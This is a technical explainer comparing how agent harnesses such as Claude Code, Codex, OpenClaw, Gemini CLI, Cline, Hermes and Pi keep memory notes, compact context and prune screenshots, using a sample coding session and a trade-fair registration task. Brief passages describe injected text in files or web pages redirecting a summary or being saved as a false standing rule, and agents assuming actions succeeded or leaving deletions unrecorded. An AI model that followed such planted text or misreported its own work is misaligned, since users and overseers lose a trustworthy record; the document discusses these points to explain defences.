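Claude saves a note only when it judges that the information would help in a future conversation, so some sessions produce none. The terminal displays "Writing memory" when Claude saves a note. The notes stay on the user's machine. Each repository has one folder, which contains an index called MEMORY.md and separate topic files for details.

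Anthropic has described the contents of memory files in two ways. The June 2026 version of its page lists build commands, debugging insights, architecture notes, code style preferences and workflow habits. An undated version lists preferences, corrections and project context that Claude can't derive from the code. Unofficial Claude Code documentation hosted by Mintlify is closer to the undated version. It allows four types of note (user, feedback, project and reference) and excludes architecture, code patterns and Git history. Excluding these keeps notes from going stale when the code changes, but it also makes the notes a poor record of the agent's work, since the edits in event G are already in the code.

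The index can reach its 25,000-byte limit before it reaches 200 lines. Mintlify describes each entry as a single line of up to about 150 characters. At that length, the index reaches the byte limit after about 167 entries. Claude Code doesn't load anything beyond the limit, so if Claude adds new entries at the end, the newest notes are the first to be left out.

Topic files never load automatically, so Claude opens one only if its entry in the index looks relevant. If the rule from event B is in a topic file, an entry that reads "Ask before every push" will preserve it much better than one that reads "Git preferences".

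Subagents don't see these notes by default. According to Anthropic, a general-purpose subagent loads CLAUDE.md but not the main session's auto memory. If the main agent handed the push in event H to a subagent, the subagent would have the rule only if CLAUDE.md contained it or the main agent repeated it.

### Anthropic's memory tool

The memory tool gives the model six commands for files in a folder called `/memories`. The model can view, create, delete and rename files, replace text, and insert lines. The model requests these operations, and the developer's program carries them out in whatever storage the developer has chosen.

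The API automatically adds instructions to the system prompt for the model to view the folder before doing anything else, record "status / progress / thoughts etc" as it works, and assume that its context could disappear at any moment, along with any unsaved progress. The agent also gets a warning before clearing, as the previous section mentioned. Anthropic also recommends the tool for information that must survive compaction, but the tool's documentation describes no warning before compaction happens, so the agent is safest if it saves notes throughout the task.

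The standing instruction leaves the choice of content almost entirely to the model. For software projects that take several sessions, Anthropic suggests a stricter routine. In the first session, the agent sets up a progress log and a feature checklist. In each later session, it reads both at the start and updates the log at the end. It ticks off a feature only after testing it from end to end. In the sample session, this log would probably contain events G and H, but the routine doesn't call for a list of deletions.

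Developers have to set most of the limits themselves. Anthropic advises them to cap file sizes, delete files that nobody has opened for a long time, and block any path outside the folder. The model also learns from the tool's description that `view` cuts off text files after 16,000 characters, so the agent has to read a long log in parts.

A developer who wants a reliable history must also prevent the agent from destroying it. Anthropic's recommended version of `create` does not replace an existing file, but the documentation also allows a version that does. The agent can also delete its notes. Since every operation goes through the developer's program, it could keep the old versions.

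Anthropic has published one test of the memory tool, in *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* (September 2025). On an internal set of search tasks, clearing old tool results improved performance by 29%, and combining clearing with the memory tool improved it by 39%. The memory tool therefore added about 8% relative to clearing alone. The announcement doesn't report how accurate the notes were, and note-taking may help more or less in coding than in search.

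### Codex memories

OpenAI's documentation from May 2026 confirms that Codex has a memory feature, though at launch it wasn't available in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom or Switzerland. A background process writes the memories, not the agent that does the work. According to OpenAI's *Memories* (2026), a technical description in the Codex code, this process starts when the user opens a new session. A model extracts a detailed memory and a short summary from each recent session that has been idle long enough. A second agent then merges the results into a handbook, again called MEMORY.md, and a summary that later sessions load.

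These memories can help with tomorrow's work on the payment project, but they don't help an agent that loses event D to compaction this afternoon. The experimental notes for GPT-6 Astra, described in the section on Codex, come closer to helping within the same session. The memories are extracted from the saved session, though, so they may include events that the agent's own summary left out.

OpenAI's code change *memories* contains much of the second agent's prompt. The agent must record user preferences, what worked and what failed, and "failure shields", which link a symptom to its cause and fix. It may not invent facts or claim checks that nobody made. It must preserve unresolved uncertainty and name the session summaries that support each lesson. If nothing new is worth saving, it should leave the files alone. *Memory Writing Agent*, a copy of the prompt that includes a path from a user's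 computer, describes the same folder structure.

Codex loads a 5,000-token summary, according to *The Memory Architecture Playbook* (Vaughan, 2026). For anything else, the agent searches the handbook for keywords. Vaughan criticises this design for treating a one-off debugging note as equal to critical architectural information. Codex does rank memories when it selects material for merging, but mainly by how often sessions have used them, and it ignores those unused for too long. This favours everyday facts over rarely needed ones, such as a note about a deleted cache directory that might matter only once, months later, when Codex no longer selects it.

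Users can decide for each session whether Codex may read existing memories and whether it may create new ones from that session. *Codex memories 三个选项的长期记忆实现*, a Chinese analysis, adds that resetting all memories deletes the memory files but not the old sessions. OpenAI calls the files "generated state" and tells users to keep required team rules in AGENTS.md or in the project's documentation. According to OpenAI's *Chronicle*, an optional feature can also create memories from what is on the user's screen, and the user can pause the feature or turn it off.

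### OpenClaw's turn before compaction

When a session approaches the compaction threshold, OpenClaw's harness runs an extra turn that prompts the model to write lasting information to disk, rather than leaving the agent to decide when to take notes. The user doesn't see this turn, and the model can reply with a code word that means there is nothing to deliver. The feature dates back to at least January 2026, when the documentation still called the program Clawdbot.

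OpenClaw's *Silent turns and the memory flush*, from September 2026, works through an example with a window of 32,768 tokens:

compaction threshold = 32,768 − 8,192 = 24,576

saving threshold = 24,576 − 4,000 = 20,576

The saving turn runs once per compaction cycle, so its note doesn't cover anything that happens between the save and the compaction. The two thresholds are also only 4,000 tokens apart, so a single 15,000-token test log in the sample session could take it past both at once. Compaction goes ahead even if the saving turn fails or OpenClaw skips it, for example because the agent has only read access to its workspace.

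During this turn, just before the agent loses its context, the standard memory plugin lets it add text only to the current day's note, so it can't rewrite or shorten earlier notes. The plugin also rejects paragraphs copied from the existing note. In November 2026 the session's own model wrote the text, but according to the September documentation, users could still choose a different model.

However, a saved note may not be in the context after compaction. OpenClaw loads the notes from today and yesterday when the user starts a session with `/new` or `/reset`, but not on every turn, so an agent that continues the same session may have to search for what it has just written. A background process called "dreaming" later promotes selected notes to the long-term MEMORY.md, which loads at the start of a session. It selects notes partly by how often the agent has recalled them. A rule about pushing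 code is therefore less likely to be promoted, because the agent has little reason to look it up until it is about to push.

OpenClaw gives the most useful advice of the four on rules like event B. It recommends that notes affecting later actions include not only the fact itself but also when the rule applies, what the agent must avoid, and what ends the restriction. The note should also identify who set the rule if that affects how far the agent can trust it. For the sample session, such a note might read: "Do not push the payment fix until the user approves. The user set this rule, and approval covers this push only." OpenClaw adds that memory doesn't enforce the rule and recommends using approval settings to enforce it.

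### The agent as author of its own record

A note can stay unchanged through any number of compactions, which solves the problem of summarizing earlier summaries. But in all four systems, a model chooses what to write and how to word it. If the agent doesn't record that it deleted a directory, the deletion will still be missing from the note after compaction.

A wrong note can do more damage than a wrong summary. Suppose the first fix in event D failed because of old data in the cache, but the agent writes that the library can't process refunds. This mistake would affect only the current session if it were in a summary, but in auto memory it could lead the agent to avoid the library needlessly in later sessions, where it would have the claim without the test log that could disprove it.

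*The Agent That Reads Its Own Diary* (2026), a report from a small business that runs several AI agents, objects to agent-written memory mainly because it argues that loading such text does harm. The business counted how much self-written text each of its agents loaded. It bases its argument on how language models treat what they read, two cases from its own operation, and a similar result from other research. It ran no controlled experiment, so the report makes the danger plausible but doesn't show how common it is.

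The notes are ordinary text files, so the user can open them and correct or delete the claim about the library. This is an advantage over the encrypted item that OpenAI's server returns to Codex, and OpenClaw's documentation recommends checking the notes when it matters whether the agent saved a fact. But the user has to know what happened to notice an error, and an omission is harder to spot than a false sentence. The user would have to compare the notes with the transcript. Codex makes this somewhat easier by linking its lessons to session summaries, although a model writes those too.

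Notes can also contain claims from outside. If an agent reads on a web page that the team always pushes without asking, it could carelessly record this as a standing rule. Codex has a setting that keeps sessions with web searches or external tools out of its memories. OpenClaw labels indexed memories by origin (owner, agent or untrusted), and its *Memory architecture* states that the model can't change these labels by writing text. OpenClaw's dreaming process never promotes untrusted material to long-term memory.

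Deleting a bad memory is less reliable than labelling it. OpenClaw's `memory forget` command removes entries it can trace to a particular session, and a preview shows what it would delete. According to OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion*, the command leaves the original transcript in place and can miss the agent's direct edits and paraphrases. If the agent has paraphrased the claim about pushing, the user may have to find that sentence by hand.

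### What the sample session would leave behind

The table shows where a model following the documented guidance would most likely save each event, and what the user can do to make sure it does. Codex's memories would be available only to later sessions.

| Event | Where the agent would probably save it | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| A: request to fix the test | Memory tool, as the status of the task | Put the task in a file |
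| B: leave migrations alone, ask before pushing | OpenClaw, as an approval rule; perhaps Codex or auto memory, as a preference | Write it in CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md |
| C: twelve files read | Probably nowhere, apart from a mention of progress | Nothing, since the files are on disk |
| D: failed first fix | Codex, with its cause; perhaps auto memory, as a debugging insight | Ask the agent to record failed attempts |
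| E: deleted cache directory | Perhaps the memory tool, as progress | Require a log of deletions |
| F: correction about the library | Auto memory and Codex, as a correction or preference; OpenClaw, as a decision | Write it in CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md |
| G: three edited files | Memory tool, as progress | Nothing, since the edits are on disk |
| H: tests pass, push pending | Memory tool, as status; OpenClaw, as an action that needs approval | Require approval for every push |

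Event F is the most likely to be written down, because a correction from the user fits almost every description of a useful memory. Event B is less certain, because an agent may treat the rule as a temporary detail of one task, and auto memory is meant for information that will help in future conversations. VelvetShark's *OpenClaw memory masterclass*, by an OpenClaw maintainer, therefore recommends putting lasting rules in files instead of relying on the chat. A later section covers an OpenClaw agent that lost such a rule while working on a user's inbox.

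To record event E, the deletion of the cache directory, the user could add a line to CLAUDE.md telling the agent to write down every deletion, but the agent might forget or describe the command inaccurately. A Claude Code hook that copies each shell command into a log file would be more reliable. The log would contain the exact command, and a later session could check the agent's notes against it.

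## Gemini CLI, Cline, Hermes and Pi: four other ways to compact

Claude Code and Codex have a model write a summary once and then continue from it. The four agents in this section also rely on summaries, but Gemini CLI has the model check the summary, Cline lets the model decide when to write one, Hermes starts a new session at each compaction, and Pi stores the session so that the user can return to any point in it. All four are open source.

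### Gemini CLI: a summary that the model checks

Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, compacts by default when the last request has filled half of the model's context window. According to sam-saffron-jarvis's *Gemini CLI context compression*, the code of March 2026 assumed a window of 1,048,576 tokens for every model, which puts the threshold at 524,288. The sample session would end at less than a third of that, but users can change the fraction with `compressionThreshold`. The rest of this example assumes a setting of 0.15, so Gemini CLI would compact at about 157,000 tokens, which the session passes when the final test log is added.

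Gemini CLI goes 70% of the way through the history, measured in characters, and looks for the next message that the user typed. It keeps that message and everything after it, and summarises what came before. In the sample session, the 70% mark falls inside the first test log, and the user's next message is the correction in event F. Gemini CLI therefore keeps events F, G and H word for word and summarises events A to E. If the user has typed nothing since the mark and the model has just finished a reply, Gemini CLI may summarise the entire history.

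Gemini CLI also limits tool results to a combined 50,000 tokens, counting back from the newest. It saves older results that exceed the limit to temporary files and leaves a shortened version of each with the file's path. The model that writes the summary still gets the full originals if they fit in its context window, so in the sample session its input would include the error from event D.

The summary, called a state snapshot, is a block of XML, a format that marks each section with named tags. It has seven sections:

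- the overall goal, in one sentence
- constraints and preferences that the user stated or the agent discovered
- important facts, such as build commands
- changes to important files, with the reasons
- the current state of the file system
- recent tool calls and their results
- the plan, with the immediate next step

Event B fits the second section almost exactly, since one of the prompt's examples is a rule against modifying a particular directory. Event E has no obvious place, because the file system examples include a created file and a read file but not a deleted one. The deletion would probably appear under recent tool calls, if the model still classifies it as recent.

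Gemini CLI's prompt also tells the model to ignore any commands in the history and treat it only as data, because a file or web page could contain text meant to redirect the summary. Claude Code's prompt is more vulnerable to this because it tells the model to follow summarising instructions it finds in the context. Gemini CLI's model could still record a false claim from a file, as an agent taking notes could, because the instruction to ignore commands doesn't cover claims.

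After the model writes the snapshot, Gemini CLI sends a second request with the same history and the new snapshot. The model has to look for technical details, file paths, tool results and user constraints that the snapshot left out. If it finds any, it writes an improved snapshot. Otherwise it repeats the first one. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compared the source code of thirteen open-source coding agents and found no other that checks its own summary.

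This check is well suited to catching oversights because the history is still in the model's context. If the first snapshot lacks the rule about pushing, the model can find it in event B and add it. But the check can't recover anything an earlier compaction removed, and, as in Claude Code, the model can consult only the conversation, not the disk.

The wording of the check directs the model towards gaps and imprecise passages, so the model may give less attention to false statements. The model also judges its own work by its own standards, so if it left out event E because the deletion seemed trivial, it may well leave it out again. Deletion commands often print nothing when they succeed, so there may be no tool result to draw attention to the omission.

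Tirmazi and colleagues prove that answering a given set of questions with a given accuracy requires a minimum summary length, whatever method produces the summary. A check can help the model use the available space better, but it can't reduce that minimum. It also requires an extra model call at each compaction, and neither Rombaut nor sam-saffron-jarvis reports how often the check changes the snapshot.

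At later compactions, Gemini CLI instructs the model to integrate everything still relevant from the previous snapshot and not to lose established constraints. This gives event B some protection that Claude Code's prompt does not provide. If the new history is longer than the old one, Gemini CLI discards the new one and stops summarising automatically. It then only shortens old tool results until the user runs `/compress` successfully.

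The recording of the session continues in the same file, so the user can replay or resume it. The agent's rebuilt context consists of details about the working environment, the snapshot, a ready-made reply that thanks the user for the context, and the recent messages. It doesn't include a pointer to the session file. Users who want a separate backup can add a hook that runs before each compaction.

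*Harness Engineering* found the same 50% trigger and 30% recent portion in version 0.50.0, from July 2026, and a newer system that condenses individual parts of the history. By then, Google had ended the service for consumer accounts, though some enterprise customers kept access. The successor, Antigravity CLI, is closed source, so it is unclear whether it kept the self-check.

### Cline: from cutting messages to summarising them

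Cline, a coding agent that works inside a code editor, used to cut off older messages when a conversation approached the context window limit. According to Cline's documentation, this was changed because the agent lost important context. Now, near the limit, Cline has the model write a summary that covers technical details, code changes and decisions, and replaces the history with that summary.

The old method put event B especially at risk, because the user stated the rule near the start. A summary can preserve the rule, but the documentation doesn't list the user's rules among a summary's contents, so the model would have to treat it as a decision or an important detail. The change applies only to certain models. With the others, Cline still cuts messages by a fixed formula, even if Auto Compact is on. Two people with the same settings but different models could therefore get different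 results for event B.

The summary request reuses the prompt cache, so according to Cline it costs about as much as any other tool call. It appears in the conversation as a tool call with its price.

In Cline, both the harness and the model can decide when to summarise. Rombaut found that the model can call a tool named `condense` when it judges the context to be unwieldy. It could do so at a natural break, such as after the tests pass, while a fixed threshold might interrupt the agent halfway through a repair. The model might also choose badly, but the harness still compacts at the threshold if the model does nothing. None of the other twelve agents gave the model this choice. The experimental mode in Codex has since given GPT-6 Astra a similar one.

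Cline's documentation claims that after summarising, "Cline remembers everything it's done", but no summary can guarantee that. It also says the user can restore a checkpoint from before the summary. This brings back the old conversation, but the user has to abandon the progress made in the task since then.

The checkpoints can also help with event E. According to Rombaut, Cline records the state of the project's files in a separate Git repository after every tool call, without touching the user's own Git history. The user could compare checkpoints to find the step that removed the cache directory, if the checkpoints include that directory. But the agent would know about the deletion only if the summary mentioned it.

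Cline keeps one list of messages for the model and another for the display. A user may therefore still be able to scroll back to the rule about pushing after it has left the model's context, and could wrongly assume it is still there.

### Hermes: a new session for every compaction

Hermes, developed by Nous Research, is a coding agent and personal assistant that people can reach through services such as Telegram and Discord. According to Nous Research's *Context Compression and Caching*, Hermes normally compacts when the conversation fills half of the main model's context window. *Harness Engineering* found that the July 2026 version compacts slightly earlier, because the code subtracts the space reserved for the model's output. It also found a minimum threshold of 64,000 tokens.

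Hermes has a second trigger at 85% of the window, which it checks before the agent starts on a new message, because messages can pile up overnight in a chat service. Hermes doesn't warn the model as either threshold approaches. Its developers removed such warnings because the warnings made models "give up" too early on complex tasks.

Hermes keeps the first three messages (the system prompt and the opening exchange) and a recent portion of the conversation, and summarises the middle. Event A is the opening request, so it stays word for word. Event B gets the same protection only if the user includes the rule in that request.

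With a window of 200,000 tokens, the documented limits are:

compaction threshold = 200,000 × 0.5 = 100,000

recent portion = 100,000 × 0.2 = 20,000

maximum summary = 200,000 × 0.05 = 10,000

The sample session would cross the threshold when the agent reads the eleventh file of event C, before it has tried any fix. However, Hermes also keeps at least the last twenty messages. If the agent reads one file at a time, these are ten requests and ten results, about 75,000 tokens. The first compaction would then remove little more than one file and the early dialogue, including event B, so Hermes would soon have to compact again.

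Before summarising, Hermes clears tool results longer than 200 characters from everything outside the recent portion. The summarising model doesn't receive those results if the steps run in the documented order. Once the failed test run in event D falls outside the recent portion, the model's input shows that the agent ran the tests but not what the error was, unless the agent repeated the error in a message. Gemini CLI avoids this problem when it gives the summarising model the original results.

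An auxiliary model, which users can choose, writes the summary. The prompt has a section for constraints and preferences, where event B fits. The section on completed work is for file paths, commands and their results, so event E fits more clearly here than in Claude Code's nine sections or Codex's local prompt. The other sections cover the goal, decisions, relevant files, next steps and critical details such as error messages. At later compactions, the model updates the previous summary instead of starting again.

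If Hermes uses a summarising model with a smaller context window than the main model's, the request may be too long and fail. Hermes then logs a warning and drops the middle of the conversation without a summary. Nous Research calls this the most common cause of poor compaction. In the sample session, the agent would keep its original task but lose the rule about pushing.

However, according to *Harness Engineering*, Hermes doesn't rewrite the old session when it compacts. It marks that session as ended by compression and starts a new one that links to it, so three compactions leave a chain of four sessions. The agent also has a text search over past conversations that works without a model call. If the agent searched for the directory's name, it could find the exact command from event E.

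Like OpenClaw, Hermes can also guard against losing facts by giving the model a last chance to save them to memory before it summarises, according to an early copy of its documentation (also titled *Context Compression and Caching*). *Harness Engineering* lists the limits of its two memory files as only 2,200 and 1,375 characters. That is enough for event B, but not for a long log of commands.

### Pi: limits in tokens and a session to go back to

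Pi sets its limits in tokens instead of percentages. Pi's *Compaction Reference* gives a default reserve of 16,384 tokens below the window limit:

200,000 − 16,384 = 183,616

With this window, the sample session would finish without automatic compaction, and the user's rule would still be in the context when the push came up. Earendil says Pi normally checks the context size only after the agent finishes responding to a user message. Until then, each request can keep using the prompt cache. The context can therefore grow past the threshold during a long task, and Pi compacts mid-task only if a request exceeds the window.

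If the user ran `/compact` at event H, Pi would keep the most recent 20,000 tokens and summarize the rest of the session. Earendil estimates that 20,000 tokens usually cover 5 to 20 turns, but here the final test log would take up three-quarters of them.

Pi requests the summary separately from the conversation. It sends the old messages as text, with a system prompt that tells the model to act as a summarising assistant rather than a coding assistant. This request can't reuse the conversation's cache, so using a different model for the summary doesn't lose any cached history. Claude Code instead requests the summary within the conversation, which lets it reuse the cache.

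Pi's summary covers the goal, constraints, progress, decisions, next steps and critical information. Event B belongs under constraints. Pi merges the previous summary into each new one and carries forward a list of files the agent has read and another of files it has modified. After several compactions, the agent would still have the names of the twelve files from event C and the three from event G. A directory it deleted with a shell command fits neither list, so the agent would keep a record of event E only if the summary mentions it.

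Pi stores the summary as plain text, so users can read it and continue with another company's model, neither of which is possible with Codex's encrypted item. Pi users can also install an extension that blocks a compaction or replaces its result.

Pi keeps the full session as a tree. Each entry in the session file links to the one before it, and a pointer marks where the conversation currently ends. Compaction adds an entry without deleting the old ones. The user can move the pointer back to an earlier entry with the `/tree` command and continue from there. The abandoned branch stays in the file, and Pi can summarise it for the new branch.

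As *Harness Engineering* notes, moving back doesn't restore the project's files. If the user returns to a point before event E, the agent's conversation no longer includes the deletion of the cache directory, but the directory is still missing from the disk. A summary of the abandoned branch could tell the agent what happened, but only if the user has Pi write one and it mentions the deletion. Cline's checkpoints can roll back the files as well.

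### How common these strategies are

Rombaut's April 2026 study covers thirteen open-source agents. *Harness Engineering* covers eleven, mostly in versions from July 2026. Six agents appear in both, so the counts can't be added together. The table groups the agents by their main way of handling a growing history.

| Strategy | Rombaut, 13 agents | *Harness Engineering*, 11 agents |
|---|---|---|
| A model writes a summary | 6 | 9 |
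| Fixed rules remove, shorten or select old material | 3 | 0 |
| The agent's structure keeps each history short | 3 | 0 |
| No compaction | 1 | 1 |

Seven of the nine summarising agents in *Harness Engineering* compact at a threshold, including Gemini CLI, Hermes and Pi. The other two, Aider and OpenHands, have their own categories in the study but also use model-written summaries. The table leaves out OpenClaw, which the study includes mainly for contrast because it passes coding work to other agents. OpenClaw also compacts at a threshold, so if it were counted, ten of eleven agents would use summaries.

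The studies differ mainly because they cover different agents. All five agents that Rombaut classifies as interactive tools write summaries. Of the seven built mainly for SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix bugs in real software, only OpenHands does. A benchmark task has a clear end, so developers can limit the history in advance, whereas an interactive agent has to handle whatever the user asks for next. Among the benchmark agents, AutoCodeRover stops searching after fifteen rounds, and Prometheus keeps separate messages for each stage of the work.

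The additions to ordinary summarising are much rarer. Gemini CLI's self-check and Cline's `condense` tool each appear in only one of Rombaut's thirteen agents, and *Harness Engineering* found Hermes's chain of sessions in no other agent. Pi's tree is less unusual, because OpenHands also stores conversations as a tree with a movable position. Keeping the old messages somewhere is more common than any of these. Rombaut classifies only Aider's storage as destructive, because its summaries overwrite the messages they replace.

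## Computer-use agents: which screenshots and actions stay visible

A computer-use agent sees the screen as a series of screenshots, which fill its context much faster than the record of its clicks and typing. A harness can save space by removing old screenshots and keeping the text of the actions. The remaining text may then show where the agent clicked, but not what was there or what happened next.

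### One step and its cost

At each step, the harness sends the model a screenshot, and the model replies with an action, such as a click at certain coordinates. The harness performs the action and sends a new screenshot. According to Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the model can also return several actions at once, for example a click, some typing and a request for a screenshot. The harness runs them in order and stops at the first failure. It needs to return images only for screenshots and enlarged details of the screen. For a click, it can return "OK".

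In the November 2026 version of the page, Anthropic puts the cost of a screenshot at roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens. If a 200,000-token window held nothing else, and each step added one screenshot, it would fill up after this many steps:

200,000 ÷ 1,800 ≈ 111

200,000 ÷ 1,000 = 200

The window also holds instructions, tool definitions and the model's own text. If these take up 20,000 tokens at the start and another 600 at each step, the larger screenshots fill the window after 75 steps. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) similarly warns that a window of this size can fill up in "well under 100 screenshots".

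The API also applies a stricter size limit to every image in a request that contains more than 20 images. In September 2026 this limit was 2,000 pixels per side, so screenshots at 1280 × 720, the resolution Anthropic recommends as a starting point for many of its models, would still be within it.

Successive screenshots often look almost the same, because a click may change only one corner of the screen. In *ReVision*, Abaskohi (2026) tries to reduce this repetition so that computer-use agents can handle longer histories. Anthropic's guidance describes simpler methods, which remove whole screenshots.

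### How Anthropic removes old screenshots

Anthropic's May 2026 post includes example code for developers who manage the history in their own program. The code replaces old screenshots with the text "[Image omitted]". The suggested settings keep the last three screenshots and remove 25 at a time, so the history can grow to 28 screenshots, or between 28,000 and 50,400 tokens, before the next removal.

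As with Claude Code's own removal of images, the batches protect the prompt cache. The history stays the same for about 25 steps, and Anthropic charges 10% of the normal input price for tokens read from the cache.

The printed code doesn't quite do what the post describes. It searches for images directly inside each message, but the API documentation places screenshots one level deeper, inside tool results. In a program that follows the documentation, the code would find no screenshots and remove nothing. If a developer fixed this, the code still wouldn't remove the oldest 25 screenshots, as the post describes, because it always skips the first one. The agent would keep that screenshot and lose a later one instead.

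The post's code replaces only images and leaves the user's messages and the agent's actions in place, so pruning removes only information that was in the screenshots alone. The post overstates the loss when it warns that the original instructions and the agent's earlier attempts "all disappear with the pruned screenshots". Anthropic considers pruning sufficient for tasks of up to about 50 actions and recommends adding compaction for longer ones.

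This advice no longer suits the newest models. For Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and the Fable and Mythos models from version 5.1, Anthropic tells developers not to remove screenshots in their own programs. On these models, editing an earlier turn invalidates the thinking that comes after it, so if a developer removes a screenshot from step 1, the agent can lose its reasoning from nearly the whole task.

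In September, Anthropic recommended server-side clearing of tool results for two of these models instead. By November it had added that cleared screenshots still count towards the request limits. The API removes them only after the developer's program has sent them, so clearing saves tokens but doesn't reduce the number of images in the request. Anthropic now recommends on-demand compaction before the agent reaches those limits.

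Server-side clearing in Anthropic's API can also keep fewer screenshots than a developer expects. By default, it keeps the results of the last three tool calls. A click, some typing and a screenshot count as three calls even if the model requests them together, so only one image might remain.

### OpenAI: from automatic truncation to long windows

OpenAI's first computer-use model for developers, *computer-use-preview*, has a listed context window of 8,192 tokens, which leaves very little room for old screenshots. If each screenshot used as many tokens as it does in Anthropic's models, four to eight would fill the window, leaving no room for text. OpenAI counts image tokens differently, but the window is clearly too small to hold the history of a long task.

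Developers therefore had to set `truncation` to `auto`, which lets the API shorten the input. The June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Computer use* guide lists this setting as required for the preview model and unnecessary for the current tool. The guide doesn't explain what the setting removes first, so a developer who relied on the guide couldn't predict whether an early click would stay in the input after its screenshot was removed. Sample code from Microsoft still sent `truncation="auto"` with each new screenshot in May 2026.

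Newer models have much larger context windows. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.4 has a window of up to one million tokens and is OpenAI's first mainline model with built-in computer use and the first trained to support compaction. The larger window doesn't necessarily hold proportionally more screenshots, because each screenshot can also be larger. OpenAI advises developers to send screenshots at their original resolution, up to 10.24 million pixels, for more accurate clicks. That is almost nine times the 1.15 million pixels that Anthropic allowed for its Claude 4.6 models.

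OpenAI's current guide has no rule for dropping old screenshots. In its examples, the program sends only the newest screenshot and the identifier of the previous response, and OpenAI's server supplies the earlier conversation. OpenAI's April 2026 compaction guide told developers not to remove items themselves when they use this method. They can turn on compaction, but the guide didn't mention images, and because the result is encrypted, developers can't check what the model retained from a particular screen.

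The sample programs stop before any screens go missing. One of OpenAI's loops stops after 20 responses, and two shorter exercises stop after six. A developer could test an agent successfully with these examples and not see the problem until a customer gives the agent a longer task.

### Why an old screen is harder to replace than a file

A coding agent can usually reopen a file that is no longer in its context and compare the old and new code to find out what it changed. A computer-use agent often can't return to a past screen because the screen no longer exists. A website may show a confirmation number only once, or an error message may vanish when the agent closes a window. Going back to the same address can load a different page.

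Rules that keep only the latest screenshots save the current screen, which the agent can capture again at any time, and discard screenshots it can't retake, such as one of a confirmation page from half an hour ago. Recent screenshots are still useful for checking whether the last few actions had the intended effect.

Actions outside the computer, such as a purchase or a sent form, are also harder to reconstruct than code changes, which the agent can inspect. The user's email may contain a receipt, or an online account may show an entry, but the agent has to know where to look and have permission to open it. Repeating a forgotten action can also do more harm than rereading a file. For example, the agent may place the same order twice.

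The browser session is also separate from the conversation. OpenAI warns that continuing an earlier response doesn't restore a login or reopen the browser. The agent might therefore have a complete record of filling in a form while the form on the screen is empty.

### Forty steps with ten screenshots

Suppose a user asks an agent to register a company for a trade fair and then collect the exhibitor documents. At step 12, the agent submits the registration form, committing the company to a fee, and the website shows a confirmation number. The agent then downloads documents and enters dates in a calendar. At step 40, it returns to the registration page, which shows an empty form.

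The harness keeps the latest ten screenshots and adds one at each step, so at step 40 the agent can see steps 31 to 40. The confirmation page was removed at step 22. If the harness removed screenshots in batches of 25, the page would stay until step 36, but the agent still couldn't see it at step 40.

The harness removes only images, so some text about the submission remains:

| Record of the submission | At step 40 | What the agent can learn from it |
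|---|---|---|
| The text typed into the form | Still there | The company's details, but not whether the site received them |
| A click at position (640, 610) | Still there | Where it clicked, but not that this was the submit button |
| The result of the click, "OK" | Still there | That the harness performed the click |
| The confirmation page | "[Image omitted]" | That there was once a screenshot |
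| The agent's comment on the page | Still there, if it wrote one | That the site accepted the form, and perhaps the number |
| The user's approval | Still there, if the user gave it in the conversation | That the user agreed, but not that the submission worked |

The comment is the only entry that can show the website accepted the form. If the agent wrote "Registration complete, number 4471", it has good reason not to submit again. Without that sentence, it has to infer the submission from the coordinates of a click. This would be even harder if the agent had first clicked the button without accepting the terms, because there would be two clicks at the same position, both with the result "OK", and only one of them would have sent the form.

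Even a clear comment could be wrong, because Claude sometimes assumes its actions have worked without checking, according to Anthropic. To prevent such mistakes, Anthropic suggests a prompt that tells the model to take a screenshot after each step and write down its evaluation of the result. This also leaves a written record after the screenshot is removed. The evaluation has to be in an ordinary message, though. The harness in this example removes earlier screenshots, and on the newest models that could make the agent lose an evaluation that appears only in the model's thinking.

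Whether a user's approval appears in the agent's context depends on how the developer collects it. OpenAI advises asking the user immediately before an agent submits something to a third party. If the agent asks in the conversation, the question and answer stay in its context. But a program can show its own confirmation window before performing a click, and the model may receive only "OK".

At step 40, the agent's safest option is to look for the registration in the company's account or email. If the agent can't find it, it should ask the user before submitting the form again. An empty form is weak evidence that nobody has submitted it, since many websites clear the form after a successful submission.

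### Making the text more informative

A developer can make this example much less risky without keeping more images by having the harness return the page's address and title after each click instead of only "OK". At step 12, the result might read "Clicked; page is now Registration confirmed". Anthropic recommends including details such as a timestamp or the state of the display with screenshots. Such text would remain after images are removed, but server-side clearing would remove it with the rest of the tool result.

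Actions can also name the thing the agent clicks. In one of OpenAI's browser examples, the agent fills in a visitor badge by typing into a field called "name" and clicking a button called "save". Forty steps later, those names would still be much clearer than coordinates. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends letting the model operate the interface through code, which can have the same advantage if the code selects buttons by name instead of clicking at coordinates.

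The developer can keep a complete record outside the model's context. Anthropic recommends logging every action with a screenshot. In the trade fair example, a person could open the image from step 12 and read the confirmation number. The agent could do the same only if the developer gave it a way to search the log.

### What happens to images in a summary

The trade fair task would probably not have triggered compaction by step 40. Ten screenshots take up at most 18,000 tokens, and Anthropic suggests a threshold of about 150,000 for computer-use agents. If the task continued for long enough, the agent would depend on a summary of step 12.

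Anthropic's example prompt for this kind of agent is much more specific than the API's default prompt. It has eight sections and requires the summary to preserve all user instructions word for word. The section on past actions includes "Forms filled and buttons clicked", which covers the registration. Other sections cover failed approaches, completed and remaining items, and the current state of the page. Developers can use this prompt with the API's threshold compaction or in their own summariser.

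However, a good prompt can't restore a missing image. If the harness has already replaced the confirmation page with "[Image omitted]", the model writes its summary from the same incomplete text the agent had. It might report the click as a successful submission, or omit the click because its purpose is unclear.

Server-side clearing followed by on-demand compaction avoids this loss because the summary request contains the uncleared history. If that history fits in the window, the model can read the confirmation number again.

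Claude Code, by contrast, leaves images out of the summary request. *Auto-Compaction* explains that a summary doesn't need them and that they could make the request too long. This is reasonable when a developer has pasted a screenshot of a bug and described it. It works less well when the agent has been using a browser, because the only evidence of a result may be in the image. Users can still check the images in the stored transcript.

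According to the description of blue-b's *pi-cap-context-images* (2026), an extension for the coding agent Pi, accumulated screenshots can also make Pi compact its context endlessly, because summarizing shortens text but leaves images at full size unless the harness drops them. The extension sends the model only the most recent images.

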